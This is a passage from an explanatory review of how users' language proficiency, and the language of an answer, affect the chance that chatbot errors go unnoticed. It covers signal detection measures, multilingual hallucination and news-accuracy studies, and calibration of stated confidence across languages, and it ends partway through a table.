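# Language proficiency and users' ability to catch chatbot errors

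## What it takes to catch a chatbot's error in a given language

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in dozens of languages, and give some false answers in all of them. Often only the user is in a position to notice. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside most of Europe, state that output may be inaccurate and that the user "must evaluate Output for accuracy" before using or sharing it. All these users have the same duty, but their ability to carry it out may depend on how well they read the language of the answer.

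In a hypothetical case, two people taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, have headaches. Each asks a chatbot in English whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and both are told that it is generally fine, though both drugs make haemorrhage more likely. The reply is wrong, because taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and doctors usually advise against it. The first reader is fluent and doesn't see why combining the drugs would be fine if both promote bleeding, so she checks the leaflet. The second reader has intermediate English and takes the ibuprofen because he understands "fine" but not "haemorrhage".

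He may be as careful as she is and know as much about medicine. A nurse with his level of English would probably have caught the error from the two drug names alone, and a fluent reader in a hurry could easily have missed it. Proficiency is one of several influences on whether a user catches an error, which is partly why its effect is hard to measure.

### From error to correction

Before anyone corrects a wrong answer, the user has to understand it, doubt it, be able to check it, and then act.

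Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the job of overseeing an AI system in much the same way. The overseer needs cues that something is wrong, and has to detect them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the overseer also needs the capability to act and an action that is feasible in the circumstances. Their framework is for people whom an organisation has appointed and trained, such as a senior radiologist auditing scans, and they insist that oversight does not arise incidentally. A chatbot user is an overseer by default, with no training and nobody to escalate to. The same preconditions still seem to apply, and language affects nearly all of them.

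Understanding can fail in two ways. A reader may realise that a sentence has defeated them, in which case they can look up a word or ask for a simpler version. Or they may build a wrong or partial meaning and never notice, like the man with the headache. (A reader can also misunderstand a *correct* answer and come away with a false belief. That is a real cost of low proficiency, but it is not a failure to catch the chatbot's error, and a study should count it separately.)

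Doubt is partly automatic. *More than true or false* describes a process that psychologists of reading call "validation", in which people involuntarily assess whether incoming information is consistent and plausible, given their current understanding of the topic, their world knowledge and their beliefs. *Validation of illustrated texts* sets out a model of comprehension in which validation works by simple pattern-matching, so a claim whose parts look related can pass even when the relation between them is wrong. Doubt of this kind requires knowledge of the subject and enough understanding of the text to apply that knowledge. Reading in a second language could weaken that understanding without affecting what the reader knows about the subject.

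Readers who doubt a chatbot's answer often have trouble checking it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes a "source barrier": when a model answers without retrieving documents, the user has no easy way to verify the answer, and when it cites sources, it may misrepresent them. A link to an English page helps only someone who can read the page. A person who knows two languages can look for sources in both and ask the chatbot the same question in each, though whether people do this is an empirical question.

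The last step is to act, which could mean discarding the answer, asking again or calling a pharmacist. A second-language reader who senses that something is wrong might blame their own English and accept the answer.

The sequence is a simplification. Someone who already knows the right answer can skip the check, and someone who rejects everything a chatbot produces will reject its errors without needing to understand what it wrote.

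### Three situations

Discussions of language and chatbot errors tend to run together three situations in which different things go wrong.

A Polish engineer uses a chatbot in English, her second language. The model is working in the language with the most training text, so any weakness is likely to lie on the reader's side, in understanding, doubting or checking. (Not entirely: she also writes her questions in English, and a differently worded question can get a different answer.)

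A Yoruba speaker who asks a chatbot a question in Yoruba, his first language, can read the reply easily. But Yoruba is a lower-resource language, with comparatively little text available for training and testing models, so the model may make more factual errors (false or unsupported statements). It may also express confidence differently, and he may find fewer pages in Yoruba to check the reply against.

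Suppose a nurse who can't read Armenian uses a chatbot to translate English discharge instructions for a patient who reads Armenian but not English. If the translation reads smoothly but has a different meaning from the original (an adequacy error rather than a fluency error), neither of them can compare the two texts to catch it, and better English would not help the nurse do so.

People move between these situations. The Yoruba speaker may switch to English because he expects better answers, and he then faces the engineer's difficulties instead of those he had in Yoruba. A finding about one situation is at best weak evidence about another.

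### Proficiency, reliance and the language of doubt

A person's first language is the one they grew up with, and a second language is any they learned later. Proficiency is how well someone understands and uses a language. Teachers often grade it from A1 (beginner) to C2 (mastery), with B1 and B2 as the intermediate levels. The order in which someone learned their languages doesn't reliably indicate their proficiency, since many second-language readers are at C2 and some people read their first language poorly. A study that only compares "native" with "non-native" readers therefore doesn't measure proficiency.

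Reliance means using a chatbot's answer without checking it, and overreliance means relying on an answer that is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is a behaviour, and their definition also includes giving a system a task it should not have. Trust is a state of mind and does not always match behaviour. A user may trust a chatbot and check it anyway, or distrust it and use the answer because time is short. A survey question about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did. The opposite failure, which the researchers call underreliance, includes ignoring a correct answer.

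A hedge is a phrase that signals doubt, such as "I think" or "possibly". A strengthener signals certainty, as in "it is definitely". In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) call hedges "weakeners". They had speakers of each language supply phrases of both kinds afresh. This was sensible because a literal translation of "I think" may convey more or less doubt than the original. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Japanese speakers use hedges to avoid sounding too assertive, while speakers of German, Mandarin and Hindi tend to use more strengtheners. A hedge helps the reader only if the model is reasonably well calibrated, meaning that how confident it sounds matches how often it is right.

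### How many errors get through

The outcome to care about is the share of all answers that are wrong and that the user accepts. This is the undetected-error rate:

**undetected-error rate = P(answer wrong) × P(accepted, given wrong)**

The second factor is the probability that the user accepts an answer when it is wrong. This includes overreliance and cases where the user checks the answer but misses the error.

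Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong in one language and users catch half of those errors. Then 5% of its answers contain an error that users miss (0.10 × 0.50). In another language, it gets 15% wrong and users catch 30% of the errors and miss 70%, so 10.5% of its answers contain an undetected error (0.15 × 0.70). That is 2.1 times the first rate, because errors are 1.5 times as common and users are 1.4 times as likely to miss them.

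A worse model alone would have raised the rate from 5% to 7.5%, and worse catching alone would have raised it to 7%. Those increases add up to 4.5 percentage points, but the actual gap is 5.5. The extra point comes from both factors being worse at once, so a team that tests only models or only readers will not see it.

The catching rate can be broken down further, roughly by the steps from error to correction. Suppose that in their first language 90% of users understand a wrong claim, 70% of those doubt it, 90% of those can check it, and 90% of those act on what they find. Then 51% of users catch the error. If the figures in a second language are 70%, 60%, 80% and 90%, only 30% do. No single step falls by more than 20 points, so a study of any one step might report a fairly modest difference.

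The two factors are not independent. If a developer removes the blatant mistakes that any reader would spot, P(answer wrong) falls, but P(accepted, given wrong) rises because the remaining errors are harder to spot. A catch rate from an experiment with an older model that made more obvious mistakes may therefore overstate how well readers catch a newer model's errors.

Rathi and colleagues also multiply rates like this. They define "overreliance risk" as how often people rely on an answer phrased with a strengthener (an expression of confidence), times how often such answers are wrong. But they measured the two rates in separate exercises, and people in the reliance exercise saw only the opening words of each response ("I think it's..."), so they couldn't react to whether the answer was wrong. The product therefore gives the undetected-error rate for confident answers only if people accept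 wrong answers as often as right ones, which assumes they can't tell the difference.

### Catching more errors, or believing less of everything

Discernment is the ability to tell true content from false. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, define it by comparing belief in true content with belief in false content, usually by subtracting the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones. They object to studies that show people only false items, because someone who disbelieves everything would score very well.

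Signal detection theory is a framework for judgments made on noisy evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses it to distinguish how well people detect errors in AI output, called *sensitivity*, from how ready they are to report an error on given evidence, called *response bias*. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to tests in which candidates check an AI's work. In these tests, a hit is an error that the candidate corrects, and a false alarm is a true statement that the candidate changes.

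Here are three invented readers, each judging the same 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong and 90 are right.

| Reader | Hits: wrong answers rejected (of 10) | False alarms: right answers rejected (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts (of 100) | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 (50%) | 9 (10%) | 5 | 86 | 1.28 |
| Suspicious | 9 (90%) | 45 (50%) | 1 | 54 | 1.28 |
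| Discerning | 9 (90%) | 9 (10%) | 1 | 90 | 2.56 |

The last column gives d′, the standard measure of sensitivity. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Wixted (2026) explains in *Signal Detection Theory* that people with quite different percentages of correct answers can have the same d′ and differ only in their criterion, the amount of evidence they require before giving a particular response.

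The suspicious reader catches nearly twice as many errors as the ordinary one, but only because he is more willing to call an answer wrong. He is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. By the simple difference that Guay and colleagues describe, both readers score the same, since each believes right answers 40 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, most of the additional answers the suspicious reader rejects are right, and he makes 54 correct verdicts compared with the ordinary reader's 86.

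The suspicious reader's undetected-error rate is 1%, the same as the discerning reader's. The formula can't distinguish the two, so the false-alarm rate should be reported with it. This matters because rejecting a true answer often has consequences of its own. Guay and colleagues point out that someone who disbelieves accurate information about vaccines may end up believing that vaccines don't work. The suspicious reader's policy could still be sensible when a missed error leads to internal bleeding and a false alarm leads to a phone call to the pharmacist, but it would be absurd for homework. Guay and colleagues ask researchers to state how much weight they give each kind of error before they run the experiment.

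Using a second language could plausibly change either a reader's criterion or their sensitivity. Readers unsure of their comprehension might become warier of everything or defer to whatever sounds competent, and either would shift their criterion. Or they might miss some of the cues that distinguish a wrong answer from a right one, which would lower their sensitivity. Better comprehension would help with missed cues, whereas a general warning to be careful mostly shifts the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that evaluations based on accuracy and reliance can miss a shift in the evidence threshold.

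(A warning about labels: in misinformation research the same words often run the other way. For Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, a hit is a true statement that someone judges true, and a false alarm is a false statement that someone judges true. Their false alarm is an undetected error in the table above.)

### Which studies bear on which factor

Tests that put the same questions to a model in several languages estimate how likely its answers are to be wrong in each language, at least for those questions, but they involve no readers. Calibration tests are relevant to whether readers doubt an answer, because they show whether the model's expressions of confidence could guide a reader who took them seriously.

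Estimating P(accepted, given wrong), the probability that a user accepts a wrong answer, requires human participants. Experiments that vary the reader's proficiency or the language of the text can estimate it if they include wrong answers and record what people did with them. Many experiments on judging truth in a second language use isolated statements instead of chatbot replies, so they are better evidence about doubt and discernment than about the whole sequence of catching an error. Experiments on hedges and strengtheners measure reliance, and they can identify overreliance only when the researchers know that the answer was wrong. Translation experiments cover the nurse's situation, but their results transfer poorly to the engineer's.

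Surveys record what people say about checking, while field studies can record what they actually do. Reports of harm show that an error got through in a particular case, but they don't show how often this happens, because errors that nobody ever notices go unreported.

To measure this directly, researchers would test readers' proficiency, give them real chatbot answers, some of them wrong, and count both the errors they accepted and the correct answers they rejected. Few studies come close to that design, so most of the evidence concerns a single factor or one step within it.

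## Tests of factual error by language

The studies in this section estimate P(answer wrong), the first factor in the undetected-error rate. Their participants are graders or annotators, and none of the studies observed a user deciding whether to believe an answer.

Error rates are hard to compare mainly because research teams grade answers differently. One team counts false statements, another counts anything that does not appear in a given passage, and a third also counts missing links, so two error rates for the same language can differ several-fold without contradicting each other.

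### The same questions, translated

In an early test, *Better to Ask in English*, Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023) took 2,070 English health questions with expert answers, translated the questions into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and put all four versions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also graded its own answers by comparing each one with the expert's. On the 690 questions about medicines, its answers contradicted the expert's 5 times in English, 23 times in Spanish, 48 times in Chinese and 51 times in Hindi.

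The press reported much larger numbers. Scientific American's *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages* reported that 10% of answers in English and about 45% in Hindi were unacceptable. Most of the unacceptable answers were less complete than the expert's, or irrelevant. Across all three question collections, GPT-3.5 contradicted the expert in 5.4% of its Hindi answers and 0.5% of its English ones. A Georgia Tech news release, *Chatbots Are Poor Multilingual Healthcare Consultants, Study Finds*, reported an 18% fall in "correctness" outside English, but in the paper that figure is the average fall in answers rated *more comprehensive and appropriate* than the expert's. An incomplete answer can harm a patient, but it isn't a false statement that a careful reader could catch.

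The tenfold difference in contradictions is striking, but the grader was less reliable in some languages. Medical annotators agreed with GPT-3.5's verdicts about 94% of the time in English and 95% in Spanish, but only 78% in Chinese and 84% in Hindi, and the researchers could recruit only one annotator for Hindi. Bad translations of the questions may also have caused some of the errors. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as a baseline.

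A newer test avoids the problem of grading prose by using multiple-choice questions. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, gave 3,300 quiz questions in six European languages to 30 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Average accuracy was 51% in English and French, 47% in Italian, 46% in German and Spanish, and 45% in Dutch. Guessing would score 25%. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the largest models tested, did better in French (66%) than in English (63%), and scored 58% in each of the other languages. So the same question can get a different answer even among well-resourced languages, but the gaps in accuracy are a few points.

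### Errors inside written answers

Chatbot users mostly read paragraphs, which can be correct overall but contain a wrong date. To detect such errors automatically, Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, built the MultiWikiQHalluA dataset. They started with questions whose answers appear word for word in Wikipedia passages. For each correct answer, they had GPT-5-mini write a false but plausible version by altering a fact, a date or a number, and mark the characters it had changed. They set the strength of the errors at random, with subtle errors more likely.

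Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the marks showed which tokens in each doctored answer belonged to a planted error. Thoresen and Smart used this data to train a small classifier for each language, on 4,000 questions, each with a true and a false answer, to predict which tokens the passage didn't support. They then ran the classifiers on real answers that five open models had given to 1,000 further questions in each language. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one unsupported token.

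| Model (parameters) | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 7 | 17 | 52 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 3 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 2 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Cogito-Qwen (32 billion) | 1 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Cogito-Llama (70 billion) | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

Larger models close much of the gap in percentage points. Icelandic trails English by 53 points with the smallest model and by 16 with the largest. The improvement is much smaller in relative terms, since the largest model's answers still contain an unsupported token about six times as often in Icelandic as in English.

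These are errors of faithfulness, meaning departures from the passage the model was given. An answer passes if it repeats a mistake in the passage, and may fail if it adds a true fact from elsewhere. The test is therefore closer to a chatbot summarising a web page than to one answering from memory. The classifiers may also be a source of the pattern. Thoresen and Smart warn that classifiers may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages, and that models tend to split words in those languages into more tokens, which creates more chances for a false alarm. Both problems would exaggerate the Icelandic figures, but it's hard to say by how much because the classifier accuracy they publish, about 90% of tokens, is for Danish and German.

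A larger study found no such pattern. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, covered 30 languages and 11 open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They had GPT-4 write questions about Wikipedia articles, more than 51,000 in all, collected long answers, and ran an error detector over them. Because they knew the detector was imperfect, they corrected its count:

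**estimated error rate = (precision × tokens flagged) / (recall × all tokens)**

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the detector flags. In an invented example, a detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens, with 60% precision and 75% recall. Of the flagged tokens, 60 are errors. Those 60 are 75% of all the errors, so the text contains about 80 errors, a rate of 8%.

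On this measure, the models' average error rates across languages ranged from 7% to 12% of tokens. Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has about 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.83%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.81%. A language's error rate did not correlate with the size of its Wikipedia or with its share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Smaller models made more errors. So did model families advertised as supporting more languages, though that correlation rests on only six families.

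This is good evidence against assuming that an error rate can be read off from the amount of text in a language. 

It is much weaker evidence that Sindhi speakers get better answers than Hebrew speakers. The articles came from each language's own Wikipedia, so the two languages had different questions. The measure also ignores how much of the right answer a reply covers, and a vague reply contains few claims that could be false. Detection is a further weakness. On errors that people had labelled, in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, the detector scored between 59 and 73 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. For the other 25 languages, Sindhi and Hebrew among them, the correction depends on errors that GPT-4 had planted. (In the five languages where the researchers could compare the two methods, the resulting estimates correlated well, at 0.83.)

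An error rate per token doesn't measure how likely an answer is to be wrong, which also depends on the answer's length. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that models write longer answers in languages they know better. At the same error rate, a 300-word answer contains three times as many errors as a 100-word one, so a reader in a well-resourced language may have more errors to catch per answer.

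Their annotators also judged whether readers would notice the planted errors, which is the closest any study in this section comes to testing readers themselves. They rated about 40% of the errors likely or very likely to fool a reader, and about 46% unlikely or very unlikely to. These ratings are the opinions of people who were looking for errors and had the reference article in front of them.

Other work on free text suggests that error rates are linked to how well resourced a language is. In *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had models write biographies in 19 languages and compared them with Wikipedia. They found that error rates varied, especially between high- and low-resource languages. In *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025) concluded that six models hallucinate very little in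 Mandarin and much more in Hindi and Farsi.

That last conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers used translations of everyday English dialogues and their automatic scores conflict. One score of factual consistency is about 90 or higher out of 100 for every model in all three languages. On another, which tests whether meanings agree, GPT-3.5's Mandarin replies score 81 on one set of dialogues and 27 on the other, where its Hindi replies score 55. Many of the "hallucinations" are also just irrelevant replies. For example, when a speaker asked in Hindi how old someone's children were, GPT-3.5 replied that it would be happy to help answer the question, which gives a user nothing false to believe.

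### Knowing a fact in one language and missing it in another

A model may give a wrong answer in one language even though it has learned the right one in another. *ECLeKTic* (2025) tests for this with questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, so answering in any other language requires using a fact learned in the article's language. One of the articles, in Hindi, is about Kreeda Bharti, an organisation founded in 1992. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the right year when the question is in Hindi but often a wrong one when it is in Hebrew.

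This could happen because the model can't retrieve the fact when asked in Hebrew, in which case it would be guessing and might name almost any year. It could also happen because the model retrieves the fact less reliably in Hebrew, in which case its answers would scatter around 1992. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question in each language and combined them, which cancels out scatter but can't correct consistent errors.

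Combining more answers steadily narrowed the gap between languages. Scatter in the answers was the dominant problem for an estimated 90–95% of the questions, in tests that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without web search. Similarly, *PolyFact* (2026) cites studies of models' internal workings in which a model may have the knowledge but fail to convert the question into a representation shared between languages, or to convert the right concept back into the right words.

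*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that inconsistency between languages has shifted to new tasks, rather than disappearing, as models have improved, and that it is more common for rarer facts. A model's answers also vary more between runs in lower-resource languages.

Users can catch scattered answers more easily than a consistent error. A user who asks the same question in several fresh chats would often get different years, and this check doesn't require a second language. But a user who asks only once sees a single year, with no sign that the model might have given others, and so needs some other reason to doubt the answer before checking it.

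### Chatbots that search the web

The tests described so far mostly used models without search. Many people use products that can search, and two large studies tested such products on news questions.

For the first, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded more than 3,000 answers, including 2,709 to a common set of 30 questions. Of those 2,709, 45% had at least one significant issue. Significant sourcing problems, which include giving no source, were the most common, affecting 31%. Significant accuracy problems, the category closest to factual error as this section uses the term, affected 20%.

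The results divide into 23 sets, one for each broadcaster and language. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% in the best set to 67% in the worst, and for accuracy alone from 8% to 40%. Luck explains some of the spread, because each set has only about 120 answers, but not all of it. If the true rate of significant issues were 45% in every set, luck alone would typically spread 23 sets of that size over roughly 36% to 54%.

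The difference may have causes other than the chatbots' command of the language. The EBU says it did not design the study to compare languages, and lists other possible causes, including the supply of sources, the strength of each broadcaster's website and differences between graders. The questions also asked the assistants to use the grader's own broadcaster where possible, which is harder if that broadcaster's pages are difficult to find. Answers in English were less likely to lack source links altogether, a difference that doesn't depend on a grader's judgment. Missing links directly affect users' ability to check an answer, whatever the error rate.

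Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, scored chatbots' answers against an answer key instead of using graders. Over 14 days in February 2026, they generated 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day articles on six BBC services, with each question in the language of its article. They put the questions to six chatbots with web search enabled. The table converts their accuracy figures to percentages of wrong answers. Each figure for a single chatbot and service is based on 350 questions.

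| Chatbot | US & Canada (English) | Afrique (French) | Arabic | Russian | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| Grok 4 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.0 | 5.7 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 12.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.7 | 28.0 | 29.4 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 45.4 |
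| Average | 8.7 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 20.7 |

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, and the other five services are close together on average. The chatbots were not generally worse outside English, and Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better in Arabic and Russian than in English.

The choice of chatbot affects accuracy as much as the language does. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong slightly less often in Hindi than GPT-5 was in English. But a more accurate chatbot doesn't necessarily have a smaller relative gap between languages. GPT-4o mini has the largest difference between its Hindi and English error rates in percentage points (19.7) but the smallest ratio (1.8). Grok 4 was wrong 4.5 times as often in Hindi as in English, so if its readers in both languages caught the same share of errors, the Hindi readers would still miss 4.5 times as many.

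### What search contributes to the Hindi gap

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify the 1,497 errors, and 71.5% were retrieval failures, in which the chatbot either found no adequate source or found a page on the right topic with different details. In one case, the BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot answered from English sources that gave 10–12%. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

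Tests with search switched off support this explanation. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 31 points on the English questions but by only about 15 on the Hindi ones, so search had been helping much less in Hindi.

This kind of error is hard for a user to catch because the answer is fluent, plausible and matches a real page. It may be wrong only by the answer key, which is the BBC article, since the English sources may use a different definition or year. Some of the Hindi gap is therefore disagreement between sources.

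Some of the gap may also come from the study's set-up. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots found harder in every language. Comparing similar topics reduced the gap but didn't remove it. The researchers also sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which may have pushed Hindi searches towards English pages.

All the error rates in the table are probably lower than those in ordinary use. When the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day test, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. GPT-5's accuracy in Arabic fell by 32 points, but the test had 25 questions per language, so this is only a hint that multiple choice hides some gaps.

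### "No matter which language"

According to the EBU's summary, AI misrepresents news "no matter which language, territory, or AI platform is tested". Read literally, this is compatible with a Hindi error rate more than twice the English one. The EBU found serious problems in every language it tested, but its range of 26% to 67% suggests they were far more common in some languages than in others.

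The two studies also differed in languages, questions and scoring. The EBU study did not include Hindi. Its common questions were largely about international stories, such as Donald Trump's tariffs and the Myanmar earthquake, which were widely covered in many languages. Suzgun and colleagues asked for particular details from each service's own reporting, where a shortage of sources in one language would cause more errors. The EBU's journalists could count an answer with no links as a significant issue, while Suzgun and colleagues scored only whether the chatbot chose the right option.

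The chatbots differed as well. The EBU used free versions from mid-2025, when quality was changing quickly. In the BBC's grading, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between its first round and the EBU's. The gap between the EBU's 45% and the table's 8.7% for English therefore doesn't show that either figure is wrong, or that errors fell by four-fifths in under a year.

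Together, the two studies support the fairly modest conclusion that chatbots make errors in every language, do about as well in many large languages as in English on some tasks, and can do much worse in particular languages for reasons that include the supply of sources. Dividing languages into "English" and "other languages" is therefore a poor way to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong.

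### When sources in two languages conflict

*Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) isolates the effect of the question's language in newer models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers gave each model two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They then asked the same question in both languages, keeping the articles fixed.

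When the English article lacked the fact, the larger commercial models found it in the other article almost equally well whichever language the question was in. Three small open models did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English. The larger models' results are encouraging for people whose language has few sources, provided that the search step finds the right page.

The result changed when the researchers put a conflicting version of the fact in the English article. All eight models tended to give the version in the article that matched the language of the question. On average, they gave the original fact 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in the same language as the article containing it. When the English article had the original fact and the other article had the conflicting version, GPT-5.5 gave the original 76.5% of the time in English and 20.4% of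 the time in the other language.

Because the conflicts were artificial, these figures don't show how often real users encounter them. When they do, a Bengali speaker and an English speaker could ask the same question, get different answers, and each find their answer confirmed by the source in their own language. Neither would see the conflict unless they could read both sources.

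## Tests of whether stated confidence matches accuracy in each language

A chatbot's hedges can help readers judge which answers to doubt only if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers have tested how closely the two match in different languages. The results bear only indirectly on whether readers doubt a wrong answer, which is one step in catching an error, because nobody in these studies had to decide whether to accept an answer.

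In *Confidently Wrong*, Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) put 1,000 trivia questions to GPT-3.5 in each of six languages. One native speaker per language judged whether each answer was right and how confident it sounded. In English, 99% of the answers sounded confident and 83% were right. In German, the figures were 99% and 78%. In Hindi, every answer sounded confident, and only 12–13% were right.

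GPT-3.5 did even worse in Amharic, with fewer than 1% of answers right, but 72% of the answers were unintelligible, so an Amharic speaker would have noticed that something had gone wrong. A Hindi speaker usually got a coherent sentence with no sign of doubt. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and these percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. They still show how a difference in accuracy becomes a difference in calibration, because GPT-3.5 was right far less often in Hindi than in English and its wording didn't change to match.

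### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

**ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|**

Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

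| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Right | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 48 (80%) | 15 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 75% | 21 (70%) | 5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 55% | 6 (60%) | 5 | 0.5 |

The ECE is 11 percentage points. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so the model's slight underconfidence in the last row counts the same as overconfidence would. The direction matters a lot to users because overconfidence encourages them to accept wrong answers, while underconfidence encourages them to reject right ones.

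A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that gives every answer 75% confidence, and is right 75% of the time, has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 50% and a perfect score is 100%. ECE and AUROC differ roughly as a reader's criterion and sensitivity do. Lowering a model's confidence across the board can improve its ECE, but its AUROC improves only if its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

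### Four signals of confidence

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross compared four ways of measuring a model's confidence. They tested 23 versions of open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. The questions had professional translations and didn't depend on knowledge of a particular culture.

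| Signal | How the researchers obtained it | Calibration | Can a chatbot user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability the model gives to its chosen letter, out of A, B, C and D | Best | Not normally |
| Agreement | Share of 10 repeated answers that match the most common one | Second | Only by asking repeatedly |
| Verbal hedge | A phrase such as "possibly", converted to a probability using human ratings | Third | Yes |
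| Stated number | A percentage the model writes after its answer | Worst | Yes, if the user asks for it |

So the signals users can easily see were the least reliable. The stated numbers clustered on multiples of five, and some verbal signals fell below 25%, the lowest confidence that makes sense for a best guess among four options. Asking the model to describe its confidence also affected the token probabilities, which users don't easily see. Their average ECE was 11 points when the model only gave a letter, and 28 points when it also described its confidence after seeing five examples.

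Whether stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities can depend on the model. *MlingConf* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5's stated confidence was better calibrated in all five languages tested, while Llama-3.1's token probabilities were better calibrated in all five.

Calibration also depends on the question format. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and had five chat models write their own answers, hedges became slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, but both were very poor, with ECEs of 49 points for hedges and 54 for token probabilities. The probability of a single answer letter measures confidence in that choice, while the average probability of the words in a sentence partly measures how predictable the phrasing is.

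The AUROC for hedges in this test was 56%. If someone picked one right and one wrong answer at random, the wrong one would have the more doubtful wording only slightly more often than a coin flip would predict. A user who checked only the answers that sounded doubtful would therefore gain very little. (The models got only about a quarter of the answers right, perhaps partly because some multiple-choice questions make little sense without their options. Chatbots that know more of the answers might do better.)

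### Calibration by language

Terranova and colleagues found that calibration, averaged across models and signals, was best in English. English had a significantly lower expected calibration error (ECE) than every other language tested except French. It also had a significantly higher AUROC than French, Italian, Japanese and Mandarin, but not German or Hindi.

Some of the difference in calibration between languages comes from the difference in accuracy. If a model sounds 90% confident in every language, each point of accuracy it loses adds a point to its calibration error. When the researchers used regression to compare languages at equal accuracy, language still made a difference to calibration, particularly for hedges requested without examples. For stated numbers, accuracy mattered more. If a language has both a higher error rate and a higher ECE, the higher ECE may therefore mostly reflect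 the model's failure to signal its errors, rather than a separate problem.

Xue and colleagues report calibration for individual languages, using trivia, arithmetic, common-sense and science questions that GPT-4 translated from English. They measured confidence by token probabilities, by the number the model stated, and by a "self-check", the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of question.

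| Model and signal | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, token probabilities | 27 | 33 | 34 | 39 | 45 |
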